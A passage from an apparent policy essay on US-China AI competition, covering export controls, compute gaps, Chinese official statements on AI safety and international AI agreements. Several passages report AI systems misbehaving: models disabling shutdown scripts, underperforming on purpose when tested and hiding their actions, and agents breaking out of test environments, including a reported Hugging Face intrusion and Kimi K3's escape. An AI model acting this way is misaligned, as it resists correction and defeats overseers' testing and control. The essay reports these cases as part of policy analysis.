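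On Parrack's figures, an American lab could match its Chinese rival's research speed with about 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This is the core of Parrack's case that America can slow down without falling behind.

### Three months or nine

If American labs worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, their lead would grow by almost eleven months every year. Published measures don't show the lead growing anywhere near that fast.

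When DeepSeek released its V4 model, it acknowledged that it was three to six months behind the best American models, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Epoch AI's broader estimates put the gap closer to seven months. The forum user StanislavKrym, replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities when it came out on 23 October, six months after an American model first beat that score on 23 April. In October, Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

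These numbers differ partly because the tests differ. A lab can close the gap on common coding and reasoning tests while remaining weak at long hacking tasks, which may be harder to learn from another model's answers. The estimates also leave out models that American and Chinese labs keep private, and the American lead looks too short when American models are missing and too long when Chinese ones are. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders know little about China's true capabilities because it runs models they can't see.

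The Cipher Brief considers a lead of a few months militarily meaningless because armies take years to absorb new technology. Anthropic thinks a government could start using a new capability within weeks. Anthropic is more likely to be right about software that finds security flaws, while The Cipher Brief is more likely to be right about anything that needs new weapons and trained units.

Chinese labs may have kept up despite a chip shortage because some of their progress comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer list smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models. They argue that the present gap between Chinese and American models matters less than what it would become if American labs slowed.

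### Ways round the shortage

China can make its own chips, import the ones Washington permits, smuggle others, or rent chips in foreign data centres.

Brookings reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned 500,000. These chips are slower than Nvidia's, and China struggles to manufacture them in volume. American-led controls keep its factories from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so the factories use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises costs. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

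According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Huawei could therefore fall further behind even if it makes many more chips.

China's legal chip imports depend on politics in both Washington and Beijing. America has licensed exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, while China is trying to do without American chips to encourage its own industry. These decisions could greatly affect how much compute China adds. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander cites a 2025 projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would roughly triple China's additions, cutting the ratio to ten. Large legal sales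 of advanced chips would cut it to about two.

Much of the smuggling went through Singapore and Malaysia. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cited earlier reports that the department had stalled on Megaspeed for months.

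### The rule of 19 November 2026

Renting chips abroad was the easiest way round the controls, because a Chinese lab could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. An American rule in force since 19 November aims to stop this. The Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent says America can't pause, but if the rule works, it will give America more room to slow down.

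Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 comparable chips.

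Data centres that work as a single network count together, so a lab can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across them. It could still rent smaller, unconnected clusters for experiments or to serve customers. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

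Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This might not halve Moonshot's pace, because the lab could put more improvements into each release. The rule may also leave it with some foreign chips.

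The compute shortage is slowing Chinese labs, but they are still finding ways to get more from the chips they have. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release has been delayed. One of the newspaper's sources blamed this partly on American labs' better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Zhipu has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models about three or four times as large.

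### Electricity

China has far less trouble with electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, Brookings reports, and over four years it built the equivalent of the entire American grid. American labs increasingly struggle to get power for new data centres.

ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, less than twice the 140 or so that Chinese ones used. The gap in AI compute is much larger. The comparison is loose because data centres do plenty of work besides AI, but it suggests that China has power to spare for less efficient chips. Huawei already makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system that uses more electricity. Cheap power helps only once China has the chips, however. In America, a power shortage could leave chips idle and shrink the advantage that Parrack relies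 on.

### Could America afford to slow down?

Larsen and Dean's proposed 15 percent cap provides a test of Parrack's conclusion. Suppose an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival obeyed the cap, while the rival kept using 64 percent of its compute for capability research, as Larsen and Dean's example lab does now. By the square-root rule, the American lab would work about 0.9 times as fast as the Chinese one. A three-month lead would last more than two and a half years, by the catch-up formula given earlier.

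This assumes that Chinese progress depends only on Chinese compute. If copying has let Chinese labs keep up with the old American pace, and would still let them do so after American labs slowed down, the same lead would last about six months. The actual time is probably between these figures, because a slower American lab would give its rivals less to copy. The AI Futures Project adds that a slower lab would also have worse algorithms and models for them to steal.

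The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while America couldn't. Parrack replies that each American frontier lab could use a small fraction of its chips to match a research effort that used half of China's compute. That is true only of a very large lab. If China has one unit of compute and America nine, the Chinese project would use half a unit. A lab with a quarter of American compute could match it with 22 percent of its chips, but a lab with a tenth would need 56 percent, leaving it little room to slow down.

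Pooling would seriously hurt AI deployment in China, though, because companies would lose chips that now serve their customers. That would make Beijing's adoption targets harder to meet. China would have half a unit left for everything except research. If America matched the project once, it would have 8.5 units left, which gives Parrack's figure of a 17-fold American advantage in deploying AI. If three American labs each matched the project separately, the advantage would fall to 15-fold.

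The second objection, that export controls might fail, is more serious. Rhodium Group has projected the compute gap under different policies. The table applies the same 15 percent cap to several of Rhodium's figures and to Parrack's, assuming that the gap between leading labs changes in proportion to the national gap.

| American compute relative to China's | Circumstances | Speed of a capped American lab (Chinese lab = 1) | How long a three-month lead lasts |
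|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 2030, looser controls and successful Chinese chipmaking | 0.52 | 6 months |
| 6 to 1 | 2027, without stricter enforcement | 0.74 | about 12 months |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack's present estimate | 0.91 | about 32 months |
| 12 to 1 | 2027, strict enforcement | 1.05 | China doesn't catch up |
| 17 to 1 | 2030, strict enforcement and weak Chinese chipmaking | 1.24 | China doesn't catch up |

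These figures are rough, and copying would shorten the times. But they show that America could keep a cap for years if controls were strict, and might lose its lead within months under the same cap if they were loose. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is an inconsistent one somewhere between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

The third objection is that America could also lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the lead already differ by several months, and a Chinese lab might not announce a breakthrough. On Parrack's figures, if a Chinese lab got two months ahead before anyone noticed, an American lab would need a little over two months at full speed to catch up. To reach full speed, it would first have to take chips back from other uses. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, a lab that slows down raises the share of its compute that serves customers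 from 19 to 51 percent, and those customers would not want to give up that compute.

Two months might not matter if AI improves gradually, but could decide who leads from then on if models soon begin to build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group calls this the fundamental question in the dispute over controls, and nobody has settled it.

### Stolen models

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Chinese spies could erase the American lead immediately by stealing the weights of the best American model. Parrack therefore calls the lead "functionally illusory" while labs remain open to theft, and says, citing a 2024 RAND study, that the labs are not on course to keep out a determined state.

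Parrack sees this as a reason to slow down, since labs would gain time to improve their security, though this would help only if they used the time for that. A pause would also make a stolen model useful for longer, because its owner would not soon replace it with a better one.

Stealing a model would not give China more chips. Chinese labs could run the stolen model, but they could run far fewer copies than American labs, and their own research would still be slower. They could catch up with a paused West much more easily than they could pull far ahead of a West that had resumed development.

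### How long the shortage might last

Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. Rhodium Group's projections of the compute gap in 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1, depending on American policy and Chinese factories. Brookings warns that chip export controls may slow China's AI now but help it later by speeding up the growth of its chip industry.

The shortage is also weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept limits, since Chinese leaders might agree to slow down even if they had all the chips they wanted. Washington could offer to relax its export controls in exchange for Chinese limits, but doing so would give up the advantage that makes a unilateral slowdown feasible.

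## How to read official Chinese statements on AI safety

The chip shortage limits what Chinese labs can do. Outsiders depend largely on speeches, Party documents and technical standards to learn what Chinese leaders want the labs to do. Officials have warned in these sources since 2024 that AI might escape human control, and Xi Jinping gave the same warning in July 2026. But governments often condemn the dangers of a technology while continuing to build it.

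### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitments

A commitment is a promise that the speaker would be worse off for breaking, because a law, a budget or a reputation is tied to it. A costly signal is a statement or act that would have a serious downside for someone who didn't mean it. Cheap talk is a statement that has little downside for the speaker, whether or not they mean it.

Speeches about AI risk are weak evidence that Beijing is willing to restrain its labs, because an unwilling government might well give them too. To use invented figures, if an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is willing, and a willing government has a 90 percent chance of giving such a speech and an unwilling one 75 percent, hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate only to 34 percent. An order to abandon a training run would be much stronger evidence. If a willing government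 had a 20 percent chance of giving one and an unwilling government 1 percent, seeing the order would raise the estimate from 30 percent to about 90. Not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 26 percent, since even a willing government may have had no reason to give the order yet.

Most official texts fall between these two cases, and the speaker's rank and audience help to place them. Ministries have to act on a decision of the Party's Central Committee, but not on a magazine essay. Xi has more reason to reassure foreigners when he speaks at a conference in Shanghai than when he addresses the Politburo, though the Party also chooses what to publish about Politburo meetings.

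English descriptions of a Chinese document can make it look more authoritative than it is. When China released the third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) said "the Chinese government" had issued it. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), named the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, working under the guidance of the CAC. Similarly, AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), a foreign database's entry for the first version, lists the framework as "enacted", which suggests a law, although companies don't have to follow it.

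The most useful check on an official statement is whether money, law or enforcement follows it. This check is also the slowest, because officials can announce a supervision system years before anyone builds it.

### One word for safety and security

The ambiguity of *anquan* affects these texts as much as the chatbot standards. On the cover of the third framework, TC260 translates the word as "safety" in the title and as "security" in its own name, the National Technical Committee on Cybersecurity. The same word appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security and in "political security", the usual term for protecting the Party's rule.

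Who or what causes the harm often shows which meaning an official intends. A statement about foreign spies using AI to steal documents is about security, while one about an AI system deceiving its testers is about safety in the sense that worries Amodei. Some passages cover both, such as a warning that hackers could take over an AI agent. The distinction matters for a slowdown because fear of foreign spies and hackers gives a government a reason to build stronger AI of its own, while fear of the AI itself gives it a reason to build more slowly.

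### Six texts, from the Central Committee to *Qiushi*

| Text | Who addressed whom | Whom it binds | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee to the whole Party and state | Party bodies and ministries, by 2029 | A system for supervising AI safety |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | Nobody by law, but it guides officials | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
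| World AI Conference speech, July 2026 | Xi to Chinese and foreign guests | Nobody | The same systems, and measures against loss of control |
| Essay on AI governance, September 2026 | The state security minister to internet officials | Nobody | Stronger AI security |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 to developers, providers and users | Nobody | Testing, company responsibility and vigilance |
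| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | A writer in the Party's theory journal to its members | Nobody | Safety technology, red lines and help for poorer countries |

The plenum decision has the highest authority and the least detail. In it, the Central Committee adopted more than 300 reforms to be completed by 2029. The one on AI safety is twelve Chinese characters long and appears beside food, medicines, workplace accidents and biological hazards. Ministries must act on it, but the Committee did not specify how. A law on dangerous capabilities would meet the requirement, and a stricter version of the existing chatbot tests might too.

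At the April 2025 session, Xi told the Politburo to win the advantage in AI and, in the same remarks, said that AI brought unprecedented risks. He asked for faster work on laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". Because the meeting was domestic and dealt with domestic policy, his remarks are better evidence of concern than a speech to foreigners would be. They also show that Xi saw no conflict between seeking the advantage and managing the risks.

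Xi's speech in Shanghai fifteen months later was more specific. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI wants an international halt and compiled the memo to show that China would cooperate, so its selection is favourable, but the quotations are useful. Xi also said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025 "controllable" could have meant that companies and users obeyed the state. "Human control" makes it much clearer that the AI itself might be the problem. Even so, safety was the second of the speech's four points, after openness and innovation.

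Officials and Party writers then repeated Xi's words. His sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control appears almost word for word in a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website a week later, in TC260's framework in September and in the *Qiushi* essay in November. On 4 November, *People's Daily* was still quoting his question about how people should live with machines that think. The repetition shows that Xi's words had become the official line, which makes it politically safer for lower officials to work on the problem. But one speech and three copies are not four separate pieces of evidence. In the example above, four independent speeches would raise the observer's estimate from 30 to 47 percent, while one speech and three copies would raise it only to about 34. A writer's additions to Xi's wording are more informative than the repetition.

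Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six AI risks in the CAC's magazine in September, and loss of control was not one of them. A reprint of his essay lists them in this order: hostile forces using fake videos and AI-written rumours against the political system; automated hacking; espionage and leaks; other countries' monopoly on advanced technology; disruption of social governance; and the transformation of war. On hacking, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers could soon find software flaws on an industrial scale. On monopoly, he complained of blacklists and technology controls. Chen urged officials to seize the initiative in AI as well as guard against its risks, and Caixin linked the essay to the national security goals of the new five-year plan.

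One would expect that from the head of a spy agency, but it doesn't represent the view of the whole state, or even the whole view of Chen's ministry. Four days later, 中新网 reported that the ministry had released details of AI agents that "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum" there.

The *Qiushi* essay contains the most alarming sentence in any of the six texts. Qing Yuan (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. Qing says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for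 "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Qing does not call for slower development. The warning comes at the end of a list that includes forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing proposes developing and sharing technology for detecting risks, leaving industry room to experiment, drawing red lines, and helping poorer countries catch up, but does not define the red lines. Because rivalry makes broad agreement unlikely soon, Qing recommends starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Under this plan, governments would be late to address models that threaten human survival, since that is among the most sensitive subjects.

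The earlier commentary on the journal's website was more explicit about slowing AI. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, discussed a recent test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Zhong described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips, and cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of losing control completely. Zhong also noted that other experts think the fear is exaggerated, and concluded that the risk was real but that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop AI. Zhong blamed the accident on America's market-led policy. But lax American policy can't be the whole explanation, because The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a British government test environment.

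### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has published its framework every September since 2024, so readers can follow how official experts' thinking has changed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as something like a declaration of goals and principles. In that version, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, competing with people for control.

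Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to protect human survival. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a change from a fixed list of risks to governance throughout a system's life. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, alongside the Party's constant attention to content.

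TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats the danger as only hypothetical. The preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, as models learn to improve themselves, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. This is the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei. A separate box describes three kinds of reported incident. Some models rewrote or disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down. Others recognised that they were being tested and did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no companies, but the last description fits the Hugging Face attack.

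In the preface, the response to self-acceleration is "attention and vigilance". Among its principles, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority", asks regulators to leave room for mistakes in supervised trials, and proposes studying common rules for catastrophic risks. It also lists export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain, so it treats an American policy that slows Chinese labs as an *anquan* (safety and security) problem.

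TC260 gives developers guidelines but has no power to enforce them. Companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR. An official researcher interviewed for the report describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators inspect a sample. These layers would catch more than self-assessment alone if regulators had access to models before release. But an official at the CAC's technical centre admits in the report that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails.

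Over two years, TC260 has moved from imagining an AI that seeks power to describing models that resist shutdown. It rewrote the passage each time, which suggests it isn't only repeating a slogan. Its proposals have changed less than its account of the risk, and a lab could follow all the principles above while training larger models as fast as its chips allowed.

### Tests, pledges and institutions

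The best evidence that the warnings affect technical work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models. In July 2025 it published an evaluation of 18 models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each area the researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment.

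No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached it for deception or self-replication, and most reached it for manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also reached it for biological and chemical risks. Hacking and automated research have advanced so far since then that these results are old. The red lines are more interesting, because a state-backed body had written down conditions under which development should stop. But the laboratory can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba obey them, and since no model crossed one, nobody had to choose between following the rule and keeping a valuable product.

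The laboratory's researchers also work with Western colleagues on the problem. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes minimum safeguards for labs whose AI does much of the work of building more AI. Scientists from the laboratory, Fudan University and Tsinghua University helped write it, which shows that some well-placed Chinese scientists share the concern. However, researchers at universities and institutes don't decide how fast companies train models.

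In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and be more open about risks. Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises, and the commitments don't specify a capability at which a company must stop. Zhipu went further in May 2024, when it joined Western labs at a summit in Seoul in promising to publish a framework with such thresholds by February 2025, but it missed the deadline. A pledge with a deadline is still more useful than one without, because outsiders can see when a company misses it.

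China has no single AI safety institute like Britain's. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. At first it mainly represented China in discussions abroad. It can convene experts but can't demand access to unreleased models. Beijing has a separate institute for AI safety and governance led by Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence in January 2026, which gave the subject publicity but isn't evidence of funding.

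The gap between tasks and resources is probably large. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, by a count that Thorbecke cites. Most are far from the frontier, so a small group of testers could cover the important ones if companies cooperated. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that defences were still at an exploratory stage and that testing was getting harder. The academy wants to embed a "safety core" in the "flywheel" of development. It presents safety as a condition for lasting growth, which is an argument for spending more on testing but not for slowing down.

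Some law has also followed the official statements. A revised Cybersecurity Law with an article on AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Wei Ping's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) describes this as the first time a national law had turned the country's AI strategy into legal rules. The article directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring and supervision, and to support algorithm research and the construction of computing infrastructure. In May, the CAC and other ministries told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and listed "operational loss of control" as a risk. These measures are closer to commitments than any speech, but like the content rules, they don't limit how capable a model may become.

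### Fear, diplomacy or control

On one reading, Chinese officials are sincerely and increasingly worried. TC260's revisions support this, and so does the fact that Party writers make the argument in Chinese, for readers who include the officials who would have to act on it. But sincere worry need not lead to restraint. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. If they think they can control it, they have little reason to stop it.

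Measures that burden Chinese labs would confirm that official worry about AI safety is strong enough to matter. The promised AI law could require labs to test models they use only internally, report dangerous results and suspend training when a model crosses a red line. A public investigation of Kimi K3's escape from its British test would be less of a burden but still informative, because it would embarrass a national champion. If the law includes none of these requirements, even after three frameworks and a speech by Xi, the case that Chinese officials are strongly concerned will be weaker.

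Another reading is that the warnings are diplomacy, meant to present China as the responsible power, appeal to countries that fear both superpowers, and press Washington to relax its export controls. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 wrote the first framework partly to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments. The committee supplied the English text itself. Zhong and Qing both end a passage about human control by objecting to countries that stretch the concept of national security, a familiar complaint about American export controls. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and thinks it would not accept a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

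Timing offers a partial test. Qing's essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, but *Qiushi* comes out only twice a month, so this may be a coincidence. TC260 released its third framework shortly before the two governments held talks in September, but it had released the first two in September of earlier years. The diplomatic reading would be more plausible if warnings about loss of control clustered around summits, were stronger in English than in Chinese, and disappeared once Washington relaxed its chip controls. So far the strongest warning is in Chinese, in a journal that Party members read. A warning can also be both diplomatic and sincere, since a government may use a danger it believes in to embarrass a rival.

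The least hopeful reading is that the Party mainly uses "AI safety" as another reason to control what people say and what companies do. Chen put political security first, and enforcement has followed similar priorities. In a campaign in the spring of 2025, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products for offences such as missing registrations, cloned faces and voices, and tools that undress people in photographs. Some of these offences do real harm to the public, but none involves a model that its developer can't control. If regulators keep punishing forbidden content but only give advice about dangerous capabilities, this reading will be the best explanation of their behaviour. New powers to inspect training runs would not settle the question by themselves, because the Party could use them to look for disloyal answers. We would also need to know what inspectors measured, and whether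 they ever stopped a politically obedient model because it was too good at hacking or at improving itself.

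## China's positions on shared limits in international forums

Since 2023, China has signed, declined or proposed about a dozen international texts on AI. The ones it accepted don't limit how capable a model Chinese labs may build. Other governments haven't accepted such a limit either, and nobody has formally offered China a binding one. China's response to these mild texts is therefore only indirect evidence of how it would respond to a strict one.

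| Text | What China did | Effect on what China may build |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Proposed it | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Took part but did not sign | None directly, but could have led to common thresholds |
| UN resolutions on civilian AI, 2024 and 2025 | Led one and supported two | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | None |
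| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Proposed it | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Proposed it | None in the proposal |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | None |
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons, 2018 | Proposed it | None, because it covers only use |
| Statement on nuclear weapons with President Biden, 2024 | Agreed | None, because it covers only the decision to use them |
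| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | None |

### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together, but each remained free to choose its own policies. The next day a smaller group, which included the United States and Britain but not China, agreed that governments should help test models before release.

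The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to setting a limit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. China took part in the meeting but didn't sign. It may have disliked the idea of thresholds, or a process in which American allies had met without it the day before. The pledge Zhipu joined at the same summit, whose deadline it missed, was stricter than anything the Chinese government has signed. Under that pledge, companies would not develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds.

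At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. The statement focused less on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration did.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, but neither China nor the United States did. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

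China signed the two general declarations and stayed out of the two texts that moved towards thresholds, testing or alerts. This suggests that it avoids obligations, though four cases are few. The content of the Paris Call can't fully explain China's absence from it, because Beijing had agreed to an incident channel with Washington six weeks earlier. The forum and the other members evidently matter to China as well.

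### What China proposes instead

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China supports testing AI systems according to risk and keeping them under human control. China also asks for discussions at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI, more representation of developing countries, and an end to "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The last request is aimed at American export controls. These three requests have reappeared in most of China's proposals since.

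The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at its World AI Conference in July 2025, has 13 points. Most would spread AI through computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and training for people in poorer countries. Under the safety points, governments would test systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. A country could do all of this while its labs trained larger models every year.

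At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was established in Shanghai in 2026. China's original proposal listed three tasks for it: cooperation on innovation, help for countries with little AI, and coordination of rules and standards. That coordination could eventually produce common safety tests. But countries join the organization to get technology, so it would be an unlikely place for them to agree to build less, and it could hardly restrain American labs unless the United States joined.

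China's record at the UN is similar. In March 2024 it supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States supported a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China also supported the General Assembly's August 2025 resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. All three resolutions passed without a vote, and none is binding. The two governments can evidently support each other's texts when those texts commit neither of them to anything.

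The panel may still be useful. Negotiators would need to agree on which capabilities are dangerous before they could cap them, and China would find it easier to accept an assessment from a UN panel than from an American or British institute.

### A narrow ban on autonomous weapons

At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development or production. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, pointed out that on the same day China's air force publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

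China's definition makes the ban narrower still. In a position paper that month, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough explosive or other force to kill.
- They operate without human control for their entire mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop beyond what people expect.

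In a 2022 paper, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can't stop and which attack regardless of target, from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them. A drone swarm that picks its own targets would fall outside the unacceptable category if an operator could call it back. A ban on that category would require China to give up almost nothing it was likely to build, since few armies would want such weapons and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China abstained in December 2023 when the General Assembly voted to have the UN Secretary-General collect governments' views on autonomous weapons.

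China was more cooperative at first in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. In The Hague in 2023, both China and the United States endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, but neither China nor the United States did. As with the AI safety summits, China's support declined as the texts became more specific.

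The most important promise on military AI came from outside these forums. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it. They set up no inspections and left themselves free to use AI for early warning or for planning strikes. The promise also required little sacrifice, since no leader is likely to want a machine to launch nuclear weapons without permission. Still, it shows that Beijing will accept limits on at least the use of AI in a bilateral deal with Washington, without waiting for the UN.

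### Red lines drawn by scientists

Stricter limits exist in statements that Chinese scientists have signed as individuals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants included Andrew Yao, the best-known computer scientist in China, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. They named five things that no AI system should do:

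- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers about its abilities or goals

The scientists also wanted governments to require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. If governments strictly enforced the first red line, they would restrict recursive self-improvement. Some of these proposals would therefore limit what China may build, unlike anything in the table.

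Later meetings dealt more with enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, participants asked states to agree on emergency preparations and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that other countries could check.

No Chinese ministry has turned any of the five red lines into a binding limit, though officials have adopted many of the concerns behind them, as TC260's framework and the *Qiushi* essay show. Some signatories also advise the government, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has headed a national expert committee on AI governance. The statements are good evidence that a Chinese negotiator could find domestic experts to design a limit, but weak evidence that the leadership would order one.

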